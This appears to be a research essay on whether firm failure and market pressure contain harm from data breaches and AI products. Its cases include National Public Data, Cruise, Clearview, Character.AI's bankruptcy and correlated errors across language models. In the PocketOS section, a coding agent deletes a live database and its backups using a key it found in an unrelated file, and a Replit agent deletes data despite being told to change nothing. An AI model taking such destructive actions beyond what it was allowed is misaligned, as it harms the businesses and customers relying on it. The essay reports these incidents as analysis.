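Most large companies survive a breach. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, and its collection of personal data was still valuable enough to attract a buyer. TJX, which owns the TJ Maxx stores, reported $178 million in costs after losing more than 47 million customer records. A year later, its quarterly profit was up 47%. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* notes that, among publicly traded companies, attackers rarely succeed against those already short of money.

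People often claim that 60% of small companies close within six months of a cyberattack. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali attribute this figure to the National Cybersecurity Alliance, which has disowned it. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure.

Even when a company fails soon after an attack, the attack may not be the main reason. Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Breaches Are Increasing Business Insolvency Risks* (2025) describes two bankruptcies from 2024. Ransomware attacks, which lock a company's files until it pays, had disabled the accounting systems of vodka maker Stoli's US business and cut nursing home operator Petersen Health Care off from its billing records. Both companies had other troubles, and Stoli said only that the attack had added to its own.

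#### National Public Data

National Public Data is a much clearer case of failure caused by a breach. The company sold background checks, and its owner ran it from his home in Florida. In December 2023, a hacker stole its database, which went on sale the following April. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, estimated that it contained about 899 million unique Social Security numbers, many of them presumably belonging to people who had died. The company told regulators in Maine that the breach affected 1.3 million people, but in court it spoke of hundreds of millions.

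National Public Data's parent company, Jerico Pictures, filed for Chapter 11 on October 2, 2024. According to The Record's *National Public Data files for bankruptcy, citing fallout from cyberattack* (2024), it had $39,225 in the bank and about $5,400 worth of equipment. Its revenue in 2023 had been $1.15 million. Customers had left because of the breach, more than 20 states were seeking penalties, and its insurer had refused to pay. Jerico is a clear example of a judgment-proof firm, because holding data on much of the US population had required almost no capital, which left almost nothing for victims to claim.

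The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the company had no insurance against another breach. The judge dismissed it on October 31. Bloomberg Government says the judge accepted the insurance argument, but the law firm Reed Smith, citing the order and the hearing transcript, says the dismissal rested on other grounds. Either way, the company received no discharge, and its creditors could resume suing it. They also lost the orderly, court-supervised closure that its lawyer had planned.

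The company had not offered victims any identity protection. If it had divided its cash and equipment among the 1.3 million people in its Maine report, each would have received about 3 cents. Divided among all the Social Security numbers in Hunt's count, the same assets would have come to one cent for every 200 numbers. The company told the court that by then the data was "relatively ubiquitous within the hacking community".

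The website closed in December 2024. By August 2025, a people-search service was operating under the same name, though the new operator denied any connection with the previous owner.

#### American Medical Collection Agency

American Medical Collection Agency (AMCA) collected unpaid bills for medical laboratories. Hackers had access to its payment system for about eight months, until March 2019, and exposed the data of up to 21 million people. AMCA's clients, not the patients, had chosen to use it, and its largest clients, including the testing companies Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp, quickly stopped sending it work. AMCA filed for bankruptcy that June, about two weeks after the breach became widely known.

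Market discipline worked here almost as its supporters describe, because the clients acted on behalf of patients who couldn't act themselves. But the patients got little from it. AMCA spent $3.8 million sending more than 7 million notices, and had to borrow $2.5 million from its chief executive to help pay for them. In 2021, it agreed to pay 41 state attorneys general $21 million, but they suspended the payment because the company couldn't afford it. Patients kept suing the laboratories, which still had money.

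#### Vastaamo

Vastaamo ran psychotherapy clinics across Finland. A hacker stole its patient records in 2018, including therapists' notes, and in 2020 demanded a ransom of about €450,000. When the company didn't pay, the hacker began publishing the records and sent patients individual demands for €200 in bitcoin, rising to €500 if they delayed. Vastaamo went bankrupt in early 2021, and another company took over its clinics. In 2024, a Finnish court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki, who denied the charges, of the hack and more than 20,000 attempted extortions.

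The breach clearly caused Vastaamo's failure, but the delay between the two mattered. The founders sold a majority of the company to a private equity firm in 2019, after the theft but before the public knew of it, and the buyer later took them to court over the deal. If a breach stays hidden long enough, the people who ran the company when its security failed may no longer own it by the time it bears the losses.

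None of the usual measures would capture much of the harm to the patients. A bank can cancel a stolen card and refund the money, but nobody can take back leaked therapy notes. Moving the clinics to a new owner kept treatment going but did not affect the copies of the notes already online.

#### 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe suffered a breach in 2023 and went bankrupt in March 2025, but the breach was probably not the main cause. Most customers bought one test and had no reason to buy another. The company had never made an annual profit, and its shares had lost about 90% of their value before it disclosed the breach. Lawsuits and bad publicity over the breach added to the company's problems, but it might well have failed without them.

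The attackers logged in with passwords that customers had also used on other websites, where thieves had stolen them earlier. They got into about 14,000 accounts this way, and a feature for finding relatives then let them collect information on 6.9 million people. So carelessness at another company, which may have closed long before, helped cause this breach.

The genetic data was 23andMe's most valuable asset in bankruptcy. Many states objected to a sale without customers' consent, and about 1.9 million people asked the company to delete their data. The court approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, a 23andMe co-founder, which promised to keep the existing privacy policy. The drug company Regeneron had offered $256 million. A different buyer or a weaker promise could have exposed customers to uses of their data that they had never agreed to. Their DNA also reveals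 information about relatives who were never customers.

The sale left money for compensation. The bankrupt company agreed to pay US breach victims between $30 million and $50 million, or roughly $5 to $8 per person before legal fees. National Public Data's victims received no such compensation, although its database covered far more people. By the time the company failed, thieves were already sharing copies of the database, and few legitimate buyers would have wanted the original.

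### AI harm that could outlast the deployer

Market discipline is likely to work better for many AI accidents than for data breaches. Customers can't see weak security until someone exploits it, but they use a chatbot every day and may notice its mistakes. The source of harm can also be easier to trace. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the advice is in the patient's chat history, whereas nothing in a stolen Social Security number shows where it came from. A chatbot also stops giving advice if its deployer closes, but stolen data can still be misused after the breached firm is gone.

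The breach evidence applies most directly to AI services that collect intimate data. People tell AI companions and therapy apps the kinds of things that Vastaamo's patients told their therapists. A start-up with very few assets can hold millions of these conversations, just as National Public Data held its files. If the start-up fails, the logs may already have leaked, or they may be the only thing it can sell. Databases of faces and voices raise the same problem, and people can't change their faces the way they can change a password.

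Other AI systems produce outputs that can cause harm after the deployer closes. Someone who uses an image generator to make fake nude pictures of a classmate can keep sharing them, and a fraudster can keep using a cloned voice. An AI agent may have written insecure code into hundreds of clients' systems, where the flaws will stay until the clients find them. Closure could make this worse, because the deployer may have been the only company that knew which clients to warn.

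A model that anyone can download may be the hardest case. If its safeguards turn out to be weak, the company that released it can publish a safer version but can't make people switch. If the company goes bankrupt, a court can order it to delete its own copy, but the copies on other people's computers will keep running.

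## AI companies that shut down, went bankrupt or could not pay

### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of market discipline is also the best available. Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), each had a notorious accident and later left the self-driving business. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded more slowly and now carries paying passengers in several American cities. This is the outcome we would expect from their argument, but customers had little to do with it.

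#### Uber

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her movements, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its software was driving. The company relied on a test driver to intervene, but the driver was looking at a phone.

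Herzberg had no relationship with Uber. Her family settled with the company within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the fatal crash, and Uber stopped testing elsewhere. Nine months later, its cars were back on the road in Pittsburgh. In April 2019, Toyota and two other investors agreed to put $1 billion into the self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, so the death had not deterred investors. Uber gave up the unit only in December 2020, when the pandemic had severely reduced its ride business and shareholders wanted a profit. Its rival Aurora took over the unit, and Uber invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

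The accident set the programme back, but Uber probably gave up the unit mainly because it was losing about half a billion dollars a year. The work continued at Aurora, which kept people in its trucks for several more years before it began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. If Aurora was more careful, the transfer counts as selection, but it came almost three years after the accident.

#### Cruise

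On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran her over. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side collision, and the taxi pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Passengers had almost no part in what followed. The injured woman wasn't a customer, and Cruise kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for another three weeks. Few of them could have known how bad the accident was, because Cruise's public statements described the collision but left out that the car had dragged her.

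The regulator acted much faster than the market. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging from officials as well. Cruise later hired lawyers to investigate, and they found that staff had tried to play officials the full video over a poor internet connection, but that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. Two days after the suspension, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

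GM's money kept Cruise in business for 14 months after the accident. GM had spent more than $10 billion on the company since 2016. It cut Cruise's budget after the accident, and in December 2024 it stopped funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money that expansion would need. The accident probably brought this decision forward, since Cruise spent most of 2024 off the road while Waymo expanded. But GM might have closed the business anyway. In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, a self-driving company in which they had invested billions, even though it hadn't had an accident like Cruise's.

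Cruise's fines were too small to matter. It agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to a California agency. The total, about $2.1 million, is about one five-thousandth of what its owner, GM, had spent on the company.

The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. She could collect because Cruise's rich parent company was still paying its bills. A start-up with $10 million in assets and no insurance might have been unable to pay in full for even this one injury.

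Cruise's failure permanently ended its driverless taxi service, but the regulator had stopped the service 14 months earlier.

#### Waymo

Waymo's caution was expensive. The company began as a Google project in 2009 and didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020. Few companies could have gone 11 years with so little revenue. A careful start-up without such a parent might have run out of money long before a careless rival had its first serious accident, so market selection may not favor the safer company.

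Waymo's cars seem to be safer than human drivers. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's own researchers found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads. But although the company has stayed in business, its cars still have dangerous faults.

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing to let children off. Federal regulators opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras, the school district counted 19 similar violations by late November. At least five came after Waymo told the district it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running, and Waymo refused.

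In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars by updating their software again. But in January 2026, a Waymo car passed another stopped bus in Austin, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, opened its own inquiry that month.

No child was hurt in these incidents. The children at risk were outside the cars, and a passenger might not notice that the car had broken the law. The school district found the violations because it had its own cameras, but most bystanders endangered by an AI system have no one recording it for them.

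#### Tesla

Tesla still sells driver-assistance software after fatal crashes, which suggests that accidents don't always drive companies out of this business. The software, which includes Autopilot, controls the car while a human is supposed to watch the road. In 2024, federal regulators reported 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Autopilot in ways that Tesla could have foreseen. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings through a software update.

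Some of the people harmed by AI products were not using them. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Florida while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

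A verdict of that size would put many start-ups out of business. Tesla had more than $36 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the award was less than 1% of that. Two months before the verdict, Tesla had started a robotaxi service in Austin with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides with no employee in the car.

The jury's award may still improve Tesla's behaviour, because in Shavell's model a company that can pay in full has the right incentive. But this deterrence comes from liability, and it works because Tesla is in no danger of failing. The fatal crashes did not make Tesla leave the business either, and it has expanded from driver assistance into driverless taxis.

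### Clearview AI

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them. It sells police forces a search engine that can identify strangers from their photographs. Everyone in the database has lost some control over who can identify them, and a few people have been harmed more seriously. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid over thefts in Louisiana because a Louisiana detective had relied on a false match from Clearview. Reid, who said he had never visited Louisiana, spent almost a week in jail.

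Almost none of the people in Clearview's database are its customers. Police forces value the product because it covers people who never agreed to be in it, which is also what harms them. Buyers therefore have no commercial reason to leave over the harm, and the only real pressure on the company has been legal.

Illinois lets residents sue a company that takes their biometric data, such as measurements of their faces, without consent. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. Investors had valued Clearview at $225 million. If 225,000 people, less than 2% of the state's more than 12 million residents, each won $1,000, Clearview would owe that entire amount.

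People from several states sued Clearview, and their cases were consolidated before a federal judge in Chicago. Clearview didn't have the cash for an ordinary settlement, and a trial might have bankrupted it. In March 2025, the judge approved an unusual settlement that gave the class of plaintiffs a 23% stake, worth $51.75 million at the company's $225 million valuation. The class would get money if Clearview was sold or listed on a stock exchange. Alternatively, the class's representative could demand 17% of the company's revenue for a limited period.

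Paying victims in shares partly solves the judgment-proof problem. A company with little cash may still have good prospects, and shares let victims collect from its future profits. The existing owners also lose nearly a quarter of the company. In a liquidation, the prospects might vanish, or a buyer might pay for the database and start again.

But the arrangement also gave the victims a financial interest in the business they had sued. Their stake would be worth about $103 million if Clearview doubled its sales and its value, but it might be worth nothing if a court ordered the company to delete their photographs. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the settlement, partly because it didn't require Clearview to stop collecting images of faces.

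In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit appeals court undid the settlement. That left the class with claims against Clearview, which was still in business but had said it couldn't afford to pay them. A large judgment may now bankrupt the company and leave the class with less than $51.75 million.

An earlier case did more to limit the harm, without closing the company or requiring it to compensate anyone. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit from the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. European regulators have had less success. They have fined Clearview tens of millions of euros, but the company says it does no business in the European Union and that the regulators have no authority over it. Fines against a company with no local assets are very hard to collect, however much money the company has.

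### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have invented. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021, and it became especially popular with teenagers. Registered minors hold 2.1 million of its roughly 21 million American accounts, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

#### The harm and who bore it

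In 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to one of the characters. His mother sued that October, and other families followed, saying the chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes children treating the characters as friends, therapists and romantic partners. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant Google settled several of the families' cases. The same month, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company and its two founders for "unfair, deceptive, and dangerous" practices.

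These victims were children who used the product themselves. They could in theory have switched to another product, but a child who is attached to a chatbot is unlikely to judge whether it is safe. Their parents often didn't know what the chats contained. The attachment that made the product dangerous also kept people using it, so the company could not detect the danger from the number of users.

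Legal pressure changed the product while the company was still in business. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2025 the company stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. By then it was facing lawsuits from families and scrutiny from regulators. This is some evidence that liability works as a deterrent, though the change came more than a year after Setzer's death.

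#### Computing costs and lawsuits

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a court paper quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court more detail in a sworn declaration. The table shows monthly amounts. Those for 2026 are averages calculated from eight-month totals that Bot Mutiny relays from press coverage of the declaration.

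| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Pay and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Highest revenue in any month | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

In 2026, Character.AI spent more on computing each month than it had earned in its best month ever. Pay and benefits brought its costs to about $9.5 million a month, $4.2 million above that record. The company would therefore have lost money even without legal costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said in its filings that its legal costs were enormous and contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable without them. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From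 Disney* also gives development costs as the company's explanation.

The lawsuits could have harmed the company beyond its legal bills. It probably lost some users and advertising revenue by restricting teenagers' chats, and investors who might have covered another year of losses also had to consider what juries might award. Adams publicly put legal trouble first, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. However, a chief executive has some reason to blame legal trouble rather than a business that never made money.

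Judging from these figures, computing costs probably made the company dependent on investors, and lawsuits probably made new investors harder to find. Koebler points out that other AI companies have similar costs but can keep raising money or draw on advertising profits. If so, a careless company with patient backers could have survived the same lawsuits.

#### What Google's deal took out of the company

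Two years before the bankruptcy, Google got much of what it wanted from Character.AI without buying the company. McKim (2026) describes in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* how Google hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and licensed the company's technology. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in August 2024, most of it to buy out shareholders. About 30 researchers joined Google with the founders.

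Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother sued in October. The deal came between the two, so the investors got their money out after the death but before the first lawsuit over it. One condition for firm failure to contain harm is that claims arrive before the company has paid out its money, and this claim came about two months too late. The $2.7 billion price for technology and researchers is enough to explain the deal without supposing that anyone planned the timing.

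The deal left Character.AI with the product, its users and the legal claims, but without the people who had built its models. Adams told the court that the company had since stopped developing its own large models and begun adapting publicly available ones to save money. The company was worth $1 billion in 2023 and sold its assets for around $50 million in 2026.

Google, however, could still pay. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the Setzer family's claims against Google, which later joined the settlement. Families who sued both companies were therefore better protected than if they could have sued only the start-up. People harmed by a deployer that has never had a rich partner do not have this protection.

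#### Who is buying it

The buyer of the chatbot service is Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Hong found that it was incorporated in Delaware on November 13, 2026, one day before Character.AI chose it to make the opening bid. Character.AI asked the court to keep the financial backer secret. The judge refused, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The opening bid in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale was $10 million in cash. The sale included people's chats, internet addresses and the risk scores that the company had given to users it had flagged, and the draft agreement put no limits on what the buyer could do with the chats. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. As with 23andMe, they were trying to stop a bankrupt company from selling intimate data that it had promised not to sell. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, they had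 warned the court that safety problems were still unresolved (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*). The warning covered age checks and chatbots that pose as doctors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Some of this pressure seems to have worked. At the auction on December 1, Smirks and Pangs raised its bid to more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer. That promise may not cover everything children wrote, because some give a false age when they sign up and others have since turned 18. The states also want protection for chats that adult users wrote as minors.

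Disney is paying $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. Harrison Dupré reports that Disney also plans to hire most of the staff. This could leave the new owner running a service for millions of people without the staff who know its safety systems best.

The court will hold its hearing on both sales on December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete them at the end of the month. The service has stayed open throughout, and users will be able to continue the same conversations with the same characters under the new owner, so bankruptcy will not stop the activity. Lawsuits and regulation led to the restriction on children's use, and the new owner will have to decide whether to keep it where the law doesn't require it.

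#### What happens to the claims

Character.AI's bankruptcy has paused most lawsuits against the company, but state governments can continue cases, such as Kentucky's, that are meant to enforce their laws. They have to collect any money through the bankruptcy like other creditors. Families who haven't settled also have to file claims there. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed didn't explain how Character.AI would treat the lawsuits.

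The buyer is trying to acquire the business without its past liabilities. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Under an order approving a sale on those terms, someone whom the chatbot harmed in 2024 generally can't sue the company that owns it in 2027.

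These orders can protect a buyer for many years. General Motors sold most of its business to a new company of the same name in a 2009 bankruptcy, and Texas sued the new company over data privacy in August 2024. According to JD Supra's *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit*, the new company returned to the bankruptcy court, which enforced the 15-year-old order and made Texas remove some of its allegations. The new owner of Character.AI would still be responsible for harm caused by its own conduct.

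The winning bid for Character.AI included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's $20 million brings the total to $44.7 million. Law360 puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, and families with unsettled claims are among its unsecured creditors. If juries would have awarded these families tens of millions of dollars, they can expect to recover only a fraction of that from Character.AI. Families who settled in January may have done better, but the parties didn't disclose the terms.

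### The deleted database at PocketOS

Clearview and Character.AI harmed other people long before they faced serious consequences themselves. In contrast, PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses, was itself harmed immediately. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs) deleted the company's live database and the backups stored beside it. According to the founder, Jer Crane, this took nine seconds.

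Press reports differed on which AI product was responsible. According to Crane, the coding tool was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. A third company, Railway, hosted the database.

The agent was doing a routine job in a test version of the system when a password problem blocked it. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it could also delete data. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and Railway's system carried out the command immediately without asking for confirmation. The rule of least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would have prevented the deletion, because the key would have worked only on web addresses.

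PocketOS bore the first loss. Its most recent separate backup was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the weekend helping his customers rebuild their schedules from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

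This case is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The deployer noticed the error within minutes and had a strong incentive to prevent another. Crane published the details, and a supplier corrected a dangerous design within days. No regulator or court had to act. Accidents in which an AI system damages the business that uses it may well be common, and the market gives companies good reasons to learn from them.

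A similar accident had already happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin described the incident publicly, the press covered it widely, and Replit added safeguards. Despite the publicity, PocketOS and Railway still had a setup nine months later in which an agent could delete a live database.

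Responsibility was also hard to assign. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while others blamed him for leaving a powerful key where an agent could find it. A rental business that lost a weekend's income could have complained to PocketOS, but PocketOS was the smallest of the companies involved and had suffered most of the damage. If Railway hadn't recovered the data, PocketOS might have failed, while the makers of the tool and the model would have lost one small customer.

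### The limits of chosen cases

These companies are well known because something dramatic happened to them. A small deployer that hurts someone and quietly closes may never make the news, and a careless one that nobody catches won't either. The cases can therefore show that an outcome is possible, such as a chatbot continuing to run through its maker's bankruptcy, but not how often it happens.

Even the pattern in self-driving cars could be luck. If a lack of money meant that only one of Uber, Cruise and Waymo could survive, and each had an equal chance regardless of safety, the most careful of the three would still have survived one time in three. The link between safety and survival looks weaker when the comparison includes Argo, which closed without a comparable accident, and Tesla, which grew despite fatal accidents.

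Hindsight also affects which companies people consider careful. If a Waymo car had killed a child beside a school bus in 2025, many people would now call the company's expansion reckless, though its earlier decisions would have been the same. A fair test would rate companies' safety practices before any accidents and then track every company, including those that never had one.

The cause of a failure is also easy to mistake. Babylon Health, a British company, offered an app that used AI to check people's symptoms. Doctors publicly warned for years that it could miss serious conditions, including heart attacks, but Babylon kept growing and listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021. It collapsed in 2023 because it was losing too much money. Someone who knew only about the warnings and the collapse might mistake this for market discipline.

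## When many firms depend on the same AI model

The companies in the previous section mostly got into trouble one at a time, and customers could often go elsewhere. When Cruise stopped carrying passengers, Waymo was still operating. But many deployers use models from the same few providers, so one fault could hurt thousands of firms on the same day, including those that customers might have switched to.

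### One thousand firms

Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, 10 fail in a typical year, give or take 3. If every failure has the same cause, none fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the other year. The long-run average is 10 a year in both cases.

The "give or take" is the standard deviation, which for N firms with a failure probability of p is

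√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between any two firms' failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3 to 10, so a small shared risk matters a lot when there are many firms.

Selection favors careful firms only if careless firms fail more often. This happens when accidents are independent, though selection is slow if accidents are rare, and anyone who hears of a failure then has some reason to suspect carelessness. But if the only danger is a fault in a model that all the firms use, and care gives no protection against it, the careful firms' share doesn't rise before the fault makes every firm fail.

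Surviving firms can also learn from failures that happen independently. With a single shared cause, there is a 61% chance that nothing goes wrong for 50 years, and a manager could easily take such a long quiet period as proof that the model is safe. An insurer covering all 1,000 firms might collect premiums throughout that time and then receive 1,000 claims at once.

In practice, firms face both independent and shared risks. If each firm has a 0.5% yearly risk of failing on its own and all firms share another 0.5% yearly risk of failing together, about five in every 1,000 fail in an ordinary year and all of them fail about once in 200 years. Someone who watched this market for 20 years would have a 90% chance of seeing only ordinary years, and would then probably conclude that each firm's risk was half what it really is.

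Shared dependence may also weaken deterrence. A firm accused of negligence can point out that it used the same leading model as everyone else. Common practice counts as evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't a complete defence. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although few tug companies supplied them. Still, a firm that fails along with its whole industry will probably get less blame than one that fails alone.

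A shared failure can favor firms that have prepared for it. If 200 of the 1,000 firms keep a second model or staff ready to take over, they may survive the bad year and gain their rivals' customers. But they would wait 100 years on average for such a year, and until then they would be paying for a backup that their competitors don't have.

### Why firms might choose the same algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms may all adopt the same algorithm even though this leaves them worse off. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm. The evaluators make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

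Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| The firm's choice | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
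|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 61.8 each. They would have got 62.1 if both had kept their own evaluators.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the same algorithm, the second has to take the algorithm's second choice, so a strong candidate whom the algorithm ranked last gets no job. A separate evaluator would give that candidate another chance.

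The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm is slightly better. Once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time, both firms gain by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4%. They also show that sharing does no harm with some kinds of ranking error. Their measure of social welfare counts only the value of the hires to the firms, not what happens to the applicants.

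*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the firms' own choices produce at least half the best possible total value, as long as each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If a source can be badly biased, the loss has no limit.

Neither paper models accidents, but deployers choosing an AI model face a similar problem. A deployer compares models on quality and price. It has little reason to consider that choosing the most popular model leaves one fewer firm able to keep operating if that model fails. This is an externality that the deployer wouldn't pay for, even if it went bankrupt.

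### How often different models make the same mistake

Deployers could avoid some of this danger by choosing different models, but only if the models fail in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The Helm leaderboard collection covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the HuggingFace collection covers 349 models and 12,032 questions.

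Good models agree on many questions because they get them right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The models chose the same wrong answer far more often than if each had picked a wrong answer at random.

| Collection | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. On Helm, the results imply that two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, a shared company adds 7 points and a shared underlying design adds 8. Each adds more than the same increase in accuracy does. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than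 99% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Questions also vary in difficulty, which matters for studies that measure similarity in different ways. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same collections in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using a statistical model that allows for difficulty. Most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some pairs of AI models seemed to agree slightly less than expected.

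However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. To show this, they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, and found almost no sign of correlation. The correlation appeared only when they added models from other companies. They couldn't tell whether the Helm models were independent or too alike for the method to work. On the more varied HuggingFace collection, the models still clustered by origin.

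Which explanation is right matters little for selection among deployers. If every medical model misses the same rare disease because the disease is hard to recognise, patients at every hospital that relies on one are at risk, and no hospital gains an advantage by choosing a better supplier. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. More varied models could help with a shared blind spot, but if the cases are hard, human doctors may miss them too.

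Errors are also harder to find when models share them. A careful deployer might use one model to check another, but when Kim and colleagues tested this, the checking models overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how varied a system is.

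#### Forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about world events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro concludes that consulting all three models is only slightly better than consulting one.

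That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters judged against the same outcomes will have correlated errors even if they never influence each other. For example, if half the events happen and two people independently pick random forecasts between 30% and 70%, the correlation between their errors is about 0.95. A better sign of a shared weakness is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

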